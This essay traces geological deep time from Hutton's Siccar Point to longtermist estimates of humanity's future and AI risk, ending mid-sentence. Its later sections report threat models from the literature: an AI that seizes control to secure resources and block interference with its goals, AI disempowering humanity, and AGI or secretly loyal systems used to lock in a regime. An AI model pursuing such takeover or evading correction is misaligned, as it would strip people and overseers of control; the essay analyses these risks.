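# Geological deep time in arguments about humanity's future and AI

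## What is deep time, and what do writers on humanity's future take from it?

Deep time is Earth's history measured in millions and billions of years. Geologists began to work out that scale in the late eighteenth century, and the American writer John McPhee (1981) named it in *Basin and Range*. The geologists' work displaced the estimate of about six thousand years that Archbishop James Ussher had reached by counting generations in the Bible, though at first nobody could calculate Earth's actual age.

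Some philosophers have since applied the same timescale to the future. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) asks how long humanity could last if nothing cut it short, and draws part of his answer from fossils and the future of the planet. The longer humanity could last, the more it would lose if a catastrophe ended it early. Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the possible causes that worry him most.

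### Siccar Point and Hutton's theory

Siccar Point is a headland in south-east Scotland where gently sloping beds of red rock lie across the top edges of grey beds that stand nearly upright. Geologists call this kind of contact an angular unconformity. It takes five steps to make one:

1. Sand and mud settle in flat layers. The grey beds began this way in deep water about 435 million years ago, according to the Scottish Geology Trust's *Siccar Point*.
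2. The layers harden into rock.
3. Movements of the Earth's crust fold the rock and tip the beds on end.
4. Weather and water wear the raised land down, cutting across the upturned edges.
5. New sediment settles on the worn surface and hardens in its turn.

The order is hard to dispute, because the lower rocks had to be tilted before erosion could cut across their upturned edges, and that worn surface had to exist before the red beds could be laid down on it. *Siccar point Hutton’s Unconformity*, a page by the International Union of Geological Sciences, adds a final episode, a milder bout of mountain-building that gave the red beds their slight slope. The Edinburgh Geological Society's *Hutton’s Unconformity* puts the gap between the two sets of rock at 65 million years. An eighteenth-century observer could not have worked out that number from the cliff, but could see that a series of slow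 processes had formed it, each of which had to finish before the next began.

James Hutton explained the sequence in *Theory of the Earth*, which he presented to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1785 and published in full in 1788. Hutton had been a farmer, and his argument began with soil. Plants need soil, which is rock that has broken down. But running water carries soil off to the sea, so the process that makes land fertile must eventually destroy it. Hutton concluded that something must also repair the land, and he proposed that heat inside the Earth fuses the sediment on the sea floor into rock and lifts it up as new continents, which then wear away like the old ones.

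Hutton also tried to time the cycle. If he could find out how fast the sea wears away a coast, he could estimate how long a continent lasts. So he compared descriptions of Mediterranean shores in Polybius and Pliny with the shores of his own day. He found no change that he could use. The strait between Italy and Sicily, for example, did not seem noticeably wider than in Roman times. The coasts were wearing away too slowly to measure, so he could say only that the time required was "indefinite". He counted three successive worlds in the rocks, each of indefinite length, and ended the paper by saying that he found "no vestige of a beginning,--no prospect of an end". He meant that he saw no evidence of either in the rocks, not that the Earth was eternal.

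McPhee tells this as the story of a man who kept returning to riverbeds and cliffs until he saw a pattern. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in May 1981, liked it very much but thought this part wrong. He pointed out that Hutton believed everything in nature has a purpose as well as a mechanism, and that the Earth's purpose was to be lived on, above all by people. The loss of soil troubled Hutton because a world designed for life should not wear itself out, so he reasoned that a restoring force had to exist, regardless of what the rocks showed.

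Hutton was also not the first to think the Earth very old. Gould cites William Hobbs, an obscure amateur who believed that the Earth was alive and that its heartbeat caused the tides. In 1715 Hobbs was already arguing that the Earth was much older than the Bible allowed and that some forces rebuild the land. His treatise went unpublished and influenced nobody, but British writers were arguing over whether the world might be eternal about a century before Hutton.

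The dates support Gould. According to *Hutton the Geologist*, Hutton presented his theory first and then spent three years travelling around Scotland to prove it. He found his first good unconformity at Jedburgh, near the English border, and went by boat to Siccar Point the following spring. IUGS credits the headland with a key role in his insight, but it can only have served as a test of his theory. If anything, this makes the cliff better evidence, because Hutton had worked out what two formations should look like where they met before he went out and found an example. His friend John Playfair, who was with him at Siccar Point, remembered growing "giddy by looking so far into the abyss of time".

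### A dated history and a name

Hutton's Earth was immensely old, but its history had no direction, and one cycle of land and sea looked much like another. Gould contrasts this with true history, in which things happen that cannot happen again. Granite formed in the Cambrian period is the same as granite formed yesterday, but the dinosaurs will not return. Geologists now work with a history of about 4.55 billion years that does have a direction. It has a beginning, a succession of life forms that do not recur and, because the Sun is slowly brightening, a time after which people could no longer live on Earth.

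Putting dates on that history took more than a century. The essayist Lewis Hyde follows the attempts in *The Geological Sublime* (2025). Charles Lyell, the leading British geologist of the mid-nineteenth century, ranked layers by the share of their fossil shells that came from extinct species, with a larger share meaning an older layer. This showed their order but not how many years they spanned. Charles Darwin tried to calculate a duration by assuming that erosion had removed an inch per century from the Weald, a broad valley in southern England. His result of 306,662,400 years was at least ten times too long.

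Geologists needed a way to date rocks that did not depend on guesses about erosion. Ernest Rutherford provided the principle in 1905. A radioactive element decays at a fixed rate, so after a time *t* the fraction left is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the element's half-life. If geologists know *T* and can work out the fraction left in a rock, they can solve for *t*, the rock's age. The most common form of uranium has a half-life of nearly 4.5 billion years, which makes it suitable for dating the oldest rocks. Geologists now date the start of the Cambrian, the period in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils, to 538.8 million years ago.

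Dates are more useful than sheer age for reasoning about the future. Dated fossils let us estimate how long species usually last, and a star's known life cycle lets us estimate how long a planet stays habitable, whereas an endless cycle gives no basis for estimating when anything will end. But arguing from past to future is as old as the theory of deep time. Hutton wrote that what has happened gives us data about what will happen, provided that nature's operations are "equable and steady". Ord's forecasts from fossils need a similar proviso, and he acknowledges that it may fail for humans because no earlier species had the power to destroy itself or to protect itself from outside threats.

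McPhee coined the phrase "deep time" almost two hundred years after Hutton's lectures, while crossing the United States with geologists and describing how they think. He wrote that Hutton had gone looking in the Scottish hills for "a breath-stopping view of deep time". Noah Heringman notes in *Deep Time in the South Pacific* (2017) that Gould praised the coinage in a 1987 book. Other writers took it up to mark the gap between geological and historical time.

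McPhee's best-known image of that gap represents the Earth's history as the distance between the fingertips of a person's outstretched arms. The Cambrian begins at one wrist, and a single stroke of a nail file on that hand would "eradicate human history".

The proportions in McPhee's image are about right. On an arm span of 1.8 metres representing 4.55 billion years, a million years takes up about 0.4 millimetres. The Cambrian then starts 21 centimetres from the fingertip, which is about where the wrist is. "Human history" is vaguer. Benson, in *An introduction to deep time in the West*, takes it to mean the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* evolved, a figure that is not in McPhee's sentence. Those years take up 0.12 millimetres, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, which a nail file could remove. The 5,000 years of written records take up about 2 micrometres, the length of a bacterium.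 *Dangers of Deep Time* suggests that pictures like this encourage contempt for humanity, but that is a separate question from whether the proportions are right.

McPhee preferred an image to a figure because "numbers do not seem to work well with regard to deep time", as he wrote in a passage that Comment's *Deep-Enough Time* quotes. In his view, any figure above a couple of thousand years, whether fifty thousand or fifty million, stuns the imagination about equally. He offers no experiment to support this, but Darwin's experience fits. Hyde notes that Darwin worked out his figure for the Weald to the nearest few centuries, then went straight back to marvelling at years "which the mind cannot grasp". However, an argument that multiplies years by people gives a result a thousand times larger with fifty million years than with fifty thousand, even if both feel the same to the reader, so it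 is worth checking which figure a writer has used.

### Longtermism and three scales of time

Most of the writers who do this multiplying are longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as, roughly, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions.

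In *Longtermism*, William MacAskill bases the view on three claims: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and what we do now can affect how their lives go. Geology can help support only the second, by showing that the future might be long enough to hold a great many people. A critic could accept the geological dates and still deny that future people matter as much as the living do, or that anyone today can do much for them.

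The argument also relies on the idea of existential risks, which Ord defines as risks "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but he also counts an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a bad world order with no way out. A war or a plague that killed billions would fall outside the definition if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Long timescales matter because the definition is about lost potential, which makes the loss as large as the future that would otherwise have happened.

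How large that is depends on the time scale used, and discussions tend to mix three of them. Greaves and her co-editors write of effects "thousands or even millions of years hence", which covers two of these scales. Extending McPhee's arm span past the fingertips into the future helps to distinguish the three.

| Scale | Rough length | What belongs to it | Length at McPhee's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
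| Historical | Thousands of years | Writing (about 5,000 years), farming (about 10,000) | 2 to 4 micrometres |
| Geological | A million to a billion years | The usual lifespan of a mammal species; the time Earth stays habitable | 0.4 millimetres to 40 centimetres |
| Cosmic | Trillions of years | The longest-lived stars | About 400 metres for each trillion years |

The top of the middle row's range is a thousand times the bottom, so calling humanity's future "geological" in length is imprecise. It could mean that we last about as long as other mammal species, or that we last until Earth becomes uninhabitable.

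Ord mostly keeps the scales distinct. He borrows geology's timescale and fossil evidence, but uses McPhee's term "deep time" almost incidentally, in a passage about culture. His opening chapter describes how people learned from their ancestors, added small improvements and passed the result on, "preserving and improving ideas through deep time". That process fits inside the 200,000 years he allows for *Homo sapiens*, less than a tenth of a millimetre on McPhee's arm. When he turns to the future, he drops the phrase, but he remarks that our history is short on a "geological timescale", asks how much of the future we might live to see, and uses the fossil record for guidance.

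Geologists have noticed that writers on humanity's future borrow selectively from deep time. In a 2023 review for *Geoscientist*, Mike Stephenson enjoyed MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, but was surprised at how little MacAskill had looked at the more distant past. He wanted to see more of its accidents. If the sea had flooded the strip of land at Suez during the ice ages, for example, our ancestors might not have left Africa as they did. Longtermists generally look to the geological record for something simpler, a typical duration. The explicit link between "deep time" and longtermism comes from a critic, Jakko Kemper, who makes it in *Deep Time and Microtime* (2024) to argue that distant timescales draw attention away from injustices in the present.

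Ord distinguishes historical from geological time most carefully when he compares two names for the present age. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch of human influence on the planet, and such epochs typically last millions of years. The Precipice is his own name for the period in which humanity is at high risk of destroying itself. He groups it with historical periods like the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution, and expects it to end within a few centuries, either because humanity has reduced the risk or because it has destroyed itself. Most of what he fears losing lies on geological and cosmic timescales.

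## How long could humanity last, and how many lives would that be?

To estimate how many people are still to come, writers on humanity's future multiply the number of people alive at any one time by the years humanity has left, then divide by the length of an average life. They estimate the years left from how long other species have lasted, how long humanity has survived so far, and how long Earth will remain habitable. Their estimates of the time left range from tens of thousands of years to about a billion.

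### Two estimates from the Cold War

In a Foreign Affairs article about nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing several hundred million people, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. Some people had put the difference at only a factor of ten. Sagan assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years and a further ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. That gave 500 trillion future people, a million times the toll of a war that killed 500 million.

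His arithmetic is right for a population of five billion, but his ten million years is about ten times the figure most longtermists now use for the lifespan of a mammal species. With one million years, his total drops to 50 trillion.

A year later, in *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit (1984) thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation was only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be "only a fraction of a second". This is also correct, since 5,000 years out of a billion is equivalent to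 0.4 seconds of a day.

People often cite Sagan and Parfit together, but Sagan based his timescale on the lifespan of a species, while Parfit used the lifespan of a habitable planet, which is a hundred times longer. Parfit also didn't estimate the number of future people. He wanted to persuade readers whether they cared a little or a lot about the sum of happiness, and he pointed out that the greatest achievements in science, art and justice might also lie ahead.

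### How long other species last

A mammal species is usually said to last about one million years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a range of 0.5 to 6 million years for mammals and around one million for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). They take these numbers from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who collected published extinction rates in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

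A rate converts into a lifespan by division. If 1.8 species die out for every million years that species live through, the average species lasts about 560,000 years, which is the bottom of the range. The top appears to come from a rate of 0.165, which works out at six million years. But that rate is for genera, and a genus usually outlasts the species in it. The slowest fossil rate in the paper that counts mammal species is 0.4, or 2.5 million years. (Estimates from DNA run much longer, but other researchers have criticised the method.)

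One million years is a reasonable middle figure for how long humanity could last, and the hominin fossil record fits it. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

Ord scales a million years down to an eighty-year life, which makes humanity sixteen years old if *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, or twenty-four at the 300,000 years that MacAskill prefers. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022), MacAskill subtracts those 300,000 years from the million and gets 700,000 still to come. *What We Owe the Future* estimates that about 80 trillion people would live in that time, assuming a constant population of eight billion and lives of around 70 years.

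The subtraction assumes that a species has less time left the longer it has lasted. A forum post, *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years*, questions this. A seventy-year-old person can expect fewer remaining years than a twenty-year-old because bodies wear out, but there is no obvious reason why an old species should be closer to extinction than a young one. If the yearly risk of extinction is instead a constant *m*, the chance of surviving another *t* years is e^(−*mt*) and the average time remaining is 1/*m*, however long the species has already lasted. With a risk of one in a million per year, a species that has survived 300,000 years can expect another million.

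The evidence favours the constant risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors cite studies of many groups of organisms in which a constant risk describes the pattern of extinctions well. Correcting MacAskill's estimate raises it from 80 trillion lives to about 114 trillion, a small change by the standards of this subject. His 700,000 years is close to the median, since a species facing that risk has an even chance of dying out within 693,000 years. But expected value depends on the mean, which is higher because a few species survive for a very long time.

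A more serious problem, which Ord acknowledges, is that humans may not belong in this comparison at all. Humans have a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which all lower a species' risk of extinction, but they also have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes raise it. Greaves and MacAskill call people today "highly atypical" because technology protects them too, so they also consider longer timescales relevant, such as the 30 to 100 million years between mass extinctions.

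Other hominins, our closest relatives, seem to have died out faster than mammals in general, and our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. Technology has also created dangers, including AI, that extinction rates from the fossil record don't reflect. A million years is a guess based only on the fact that humans are mammals, and it leaves out much else that we know about them.

### Humanity's own survival record

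Another approach uses only the fact that humans are still here. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been high, our ancestors would probably not have lasted this long, so their survival limits how high that risk could have been.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start with the formula above, which gives a chance of e^(−200,000*m*) of surviving 200,000 years at a yearly risk *m*. If *m* is 1 in 87,000, the exponent is −2.3 and the chance is about 10%. If *m* is 1 in 14,000, the exponent is about −14 and the chance is less than one in a million. They conclude that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, though a longer record of survival would lower both limits.

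| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits on the yearly risk, but they are easy to misread as forecasts. Greaves and MacAskill turn the 1 in 87,000 into an expected future of "at least 87,000 years". That minimum is low because 200,000 years of survival cannot rule out yearly risks much smaller than 1 in 87,000. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), by the risk researcher Seth Baum, instead estimates the risk with an engineering formula for failures that have never happened, 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of years without one. For 200,000 years, the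 formula gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 600,000, which is not far from the fossil benchmark.

A long record of survival may reflect survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can count its years, and if science takes a long time to develop, every species that counts them will find a long record, however dangerous its world has been.

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tested this by adding a step that early humans had to complete before they could study their own past. In the simplest version, the step happens by chance at a constant rate, and the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 per year and the step usually took a million years, almost every such species would die out before completing it. The few that did complete it would have done so within about 1,000 years, so they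 would look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

The reasoning fails if species always need a fixed time to develop science. If none could do so in under 195,000 years, we could learn almost nothing from a survival record of 200,000 years. The authors find this implausible, and note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The timing of cultural change can therefore vary by more than 100,000 years, though art is very different from science. The extinction rates of other mammals are a better check, because they don't depend on whether anyone evolved to measure them, and they are consistent with the limits.

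Baum's main objection is that humanity's survival record mostly covers foragers, not modern civilisation. He accepts that asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are probably about as frequent now as they were 100,000 years ago, but the population they would strike has changed. Foragers did not depend on power grids or global trade in food, and there may be natural disasters that they could have withstood but modern civilisation could not. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival cannot show that civilisation is resilient.

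The 2019 paper concedes that its limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. It notes that modern travel could spread a disease further, or that a government could mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack, but adds that such effects would have to be very large to matter. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

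This is a good reply about extinction, but Baum is equally concerned with the collapse of civilisation, about which the survival record gives little reassurance. A collapse could greatly reduce the number of future lives even if humanity survived. According to Ord, the Han dynasty's sixty million people were about ten times the world's forager population at its peak. If humanity lasted another million years as six million foragers who each lived for 30 years, there would be about 200 billion future lives, hundreds of times fewer than in MacAskill's sum. The survival record supports the number of years in that sum, but not the population of eight billion.

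### The habitable window

Estimates that assume humans will outlast other mammals need to account for when Earth will stop supporting human life. The brightening Sun threatens life through heat and a shortage of carbon dioxide. Silicate rocks weather faster in a warmer climate, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air and eventually locks it up in carbonate rock. This weakens the greenhouse effect and offsets some of the warming, but it also deprives plants of the carbon dioxide they need for photosynthesis.

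Most trees and many food crops use a type of photosynthesis called C3, which would fail first as carbon dioxide declined. Plants that use the C4 type could continue until carbon dioxide fell to about 10 parts per million, compared with more than 400 today. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) puts the end of plants 0.9 billion years away and assumes that intelligent life on Earth would end with them. Without plants, the food chain would collapse and oxygen would run down. Mammals and birds would be the first animals to die out because they need so much oxygen.

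Estimates of the time left have grown. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had about 100 million years left, so when Parfit wrote "at least another billion", his figure was ten times the published one for plants. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting revised the estimate in 1992. The *End Notes* to What We Owe the Future give their result as 500 million years, while the *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) gives it as about a billion. The two are compatible because the shorter figure is for C3 plants and the longer one is for C4 plants, which can survive until carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million.

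MacAskill cites two more recent estimates: that complex multicellular life will end in about 0.8 billion years, and that Earth will become too hot for the human body in about 1.3 billion. He uses 500 million years to be cautious, because it is unclear which limit will come first.

Research that he does not cite supports both longer and shorter estimates. Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard calculated in 2021 that the atmosphere will keep more than 1% of its present oxygen for about 1.1 billion years. People need far more oxygen than that, so their limit would come somewhat earlier. Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues gave a much shorter time for land mammals in 2023. They modelled the supercontinent that should form in about 250 million years and found that heat would leave only 8 to 16% of its land habitable for mammals. In their model, volcanoes release too much carbon dioxide as the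 continents merge, and a brighter Sun and an interior far from the sea add to the heat.

The newest estimates for plants are longer. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, reconsidered how strongly weathering responds to temperature. If the response is weak, as recent data suggest, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and rises again for a time. Land plants would then last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat stops photosynthesis. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a three-dimensional climate model, finding that some plant life could survive almost until the planet begins to lose its oceans.

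None of this adds much time for people. If plants escape starvation, heat becomes the limit, and people would overheat before the hardiest plants did. The estimate of 1.3 billion years for the human body therefore still works as an outer bound, and MacAskill's 500 million looks cautious except when compared with the supercontinent study, which considers mammals without air conditioning. Over such periods, people might also shade the planet from some of the sunlight, as Baum mentions. These studies differ from each other much less than any of them differs from the species benchmark. But the habitable window only shows when people would have to adapt or leave, not whether they will survive until then.

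### From years to lives

If the population stayed at today's level for MacAskill's 500 million years, there would be about 57,000 trillion lives, some 700 times his figure of 80 trillion. But the population could change. Greaves and MacAskill cite a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and note that most estimates of what Earth can sustain are above five billion. They think technology might eventually support a trillion people, but acknowledge that low birth rates could instead cause a long decline.

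They then consider life beyond Earth. Their table, based on figures from Toby Newberry, covers three settings, with and without digital life, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. 10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, species benchmark | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
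| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Only the top row is based mainly on geology, and even its figure of ten billion lives per century comes from demography. The row for digital life on Earth keeps the fossil timescale but multiplies the population by 10,000, assuming that machines can be conscious. The durations for the Solar System and the Milky Way come from astronomical estimates of how long stars will shine, which don't show whether anyone will travel to them.

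For space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill argue mostly from the absence of known obstacles. They say that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for conscious machines, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen. This is a fair argument against giving these futures a probability of zero, but it only weakly supports any particular probability. We also have no record of other civilisations from which to estimate one, as fossils let us estimate how long species last.

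The bottom row of the table is larger than the top row by 31 powers of ten. Only seven of those come from humanity lasting longer, and the other 24 come from fitting more lives into each century.

The largest scenarios dominate any average across possible futures. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number of future lives, far more than any future on Earth could add. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, but they recognise that some readers will not want a conclusion that depends on tiny chances of speculative futures. For those readers, they also offer a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

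The table omits the case in which people stay on Earth, remain biological and last as long as the planet is habitable. At ten billion lives per century, a billion years would give 10^17 lives. So a reader who accepts the geology but rejects both speculations would estimate between 10^14 and 10^17 future lives, provided that both civilisation and the species last.

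## How do these timescales become an argument about AI?

A long future is not by itself a reason to worry about AI. The longtermist argument about AI has four premises:

1. Humanity's future could be very long.
2. Natural causes are unlikely to end it soon, so the main danger comes from people.
3. AI is a leading source of that danger.
4. What AI does to the world could last as long as civilisation.

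Fossils, astronomy and humanity's survival record support the claims about a long future and low natural risk. There is no such evidence for claims about AI, so writers rely on expert judgement and on reasoning about how an AI-run world might work.

### Where the danger comes from

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000, or about one in a million per year, which matches the species benchmark. But he put the total risk for the century at 1 in 6, more than 1,600 times as high, with nearly all of it coming from human activity. He estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

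Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the risks people pose to themselves exceeded the natural risks only in the twentieth century, with the atomic bomb. If he is right, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no evidence that it will survive its own inventions.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI started from the view, common among experts at the time, that AI had a roughly even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. These figures imply about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. He was writing more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Some forecasters now expect such AI within a few years, and anyone who agrees with them and still accepts the 1 in 5 figure should raise the total risk from 1 in 10 towards 1 in 5.

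Other estimates from before 2021 were similar. Greaves and MacAskill cite two surveys with a median answer of 5%, one of 352 AI researchers and one of attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The conference attendees might be expected to worry more than most people, but there is less reason to suspect such a bias among the AI researchers.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) gives the period as ten years and adds that Hubinger considers current risks low. Ord's number is similar, but it covers a century and includes every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction.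 Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement, and critics dispute estimates of this size.

AI could also change the risks that Ord counted separately. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes how AI might make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, or help a country find and destroy another's hidden nuclear launch sites, which would weaken deterrence. It also discusses lasting benefits, such as an end to all disease.

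### Why the effects might last

The effects of most actions fade over time. If an action does half as much good each century as it did in the one before, its total good is about twice that of the first century, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. Greaves and MacAskill call the idea that effects fade like this the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept that it holds for some decisions. If it held for all decisions, the length of the future would barely affect what anyone should do now.

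One argument uses the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that is expected to last an extremely long time once it begins. Suppose that there are two such states, one much better than the other, and that the world might soon settle into either. Anyone who can change the odds now can have an effect that doesn't fade. If an action raises the chance of the better state by *p*, and that state is better by *v* per century for *T* centuries, the expected gain is *p* × *v* × *T*. Deep time enters the argument as *T*, but *T* is how long the difference between the states lasts, which could be short even on a planet that stays habitable for a billion years.

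Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill also treat humanity's continued existence as a persistent state. This claim is less secure, because humanity will last for geological timescales only if the risk of extinction falls once the present dangers have passed.

They describe two further persistent states that AI could bring about. In one, an AI system far more capable than people takes control to secure resources and prevent interference with its goals. In the other, an authoritarian country develops such a system first and uses it to dominate the world. The country's leader eventually hands power to an AI with the same ideology. An AI ruler would not age and could copy itself, so either regime might last as long as civilisation.

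These dangers need different remedies. Research that makes AI more obedient would reduce the risk of a takeover, which happens because people fail to make AI do what they intend. But it could leave the risk of dictatorship unchanged, or raise it, because the dictatorship depends on AI obeying the wrong person.

### An empty world or an occupied one

Civilisation might return to Earth after human extinction. If the disaster spared most other mammals, one of them might eventually give rise to another technological species. There would probably be enough time. Mammals took about 66 million years after the extinction of the dinosaurs to produce humans. MacAskill's habitable window of 500 million years is more than seven times as long, and the 250 million years before the next supercontinent is almost four times as long.

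It is harder to say whether that would happen. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris expects intelligence to recur, according to the online magazine Big Think, and points to tool-using crows, problem-solving dolphins and octopuses that escape their enclosures. Gould held that life's history would turn out completely differently if it ran again. Conway Morris's examples show that some intelligence has evolved by several routes. But civilisation depends on accumulating knowledge over generations, and none of these animals has done that as people have.

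The magazine's other example, the Aldabra rail, is weaker. This bird, from an island in the Indian Ocean, died out in a flood and then evolved again. But both populations descended from the same flying species in Madagascar, and both lost the ability to fly, which is easier than gaining a new ability.

Ord told the magazine that re-evolution after extinction offers "a much smaller chance than people imagine". MacAskill also expressed doubts in What We Owe the Future, noting that we see no sign of other civilisations, which suggests that at least one step between lifeless matter and advanced technology is extremely unlikely. If that step came between the early mammals and humans, the survival of other mammals would not help much.

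By 2025 MacAskill thought that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, the chance of a replacement species was above 50%. He gave this estimate in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If no such species arose, he thought it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Taking both chances as 50% leaves a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, the long-term loss from human extinction is then about 75% smaller than if nothing replaced us. However, according to a footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay, the most likely ways for intelligent life to end would also seriously threaten Earth's habitability.

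MacAskill expects that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, and would plausibly keep aliens out. Humanity would lose control over the future, and the AI's civilisation would take its place.

People who think that some civilisation is better than none, but that nobody can predict which civilisations would be better, therefore have a long-term reason to prevent extinction but none to prevent an AI takeover. To oppose a takeover for the sake of the far future, they have to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. On a view that counts only welfare, it would be worse if the AIs were not conscious, because a world of unconscious machines is as bad as an empty one. If the AIs were conscious, their lives would count too.

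MacAskill suspects that most readers will judge the AI civilisation to be worse. He argues that if they can make that judgement, they have no strong reason to refuse to compare human-run futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. That makes an AI-backed dictatorship a longtermist concern even if nobody dies.

### How AI could fix values in place

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how lock-in could happen in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work that people can. They define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, so that far fewer outcomes remain likely. A society could keep changing after lock-in, as long as it stayed within that narrower range.

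MacAskill's summary of their argument imagines a dominant power that wants a constitution to last indefinitely. It could do so in four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge of the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies in several places, so that no single accident can destroy the system.
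4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the working versions have drifted away from its goals.

Past rulers had nothing like the fourth step. Judges have to interpret what dead founders meant, whereas a stored copy of a founder could answer the judges' questions. But the scheme requires a way to give an AI a precise goal and verify it, and current methods are imperfect.

Other technologies could remove further causes of political change. Rulers who did not age would not need successors. People will also be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create, so a regime could fill its society with minds that support it. It would then have little need for surveillance. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of research on lock-in, adds that a small group might seize power through AI systems secretly loyal to it, and recommends audits to detect such systems.

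MacAskill argues that a regime could start with temporary control and extend it. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the terms kept doubling, seventeen of them would cover more than a million years. Even if each of the sixteen renewals had a 5% chance of failing, the regime would have a 44% chance of surviving them all. With fixed ten-year terms and the same chance of failure at each renewal, it would last about 200 years on average.

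The argument depends heavily on whether a regime can use each period of control to secure a longer one, and no past regime has shown that this is possible. One of MacAskill's examples of lasting values is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its founders' ideas for about 250 years, or one four-thousandth of a million years. He is not confident that permanent lock-in will become possible, but he thinks it likely enough this century to justify work on preventing bad versions of it.

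### What $100 would buy

In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill compared spending to prevent AI catastrophes with giving to one of the most cost-effective charities they knew, which provides insecticide-treated bednets. The bednets save one life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

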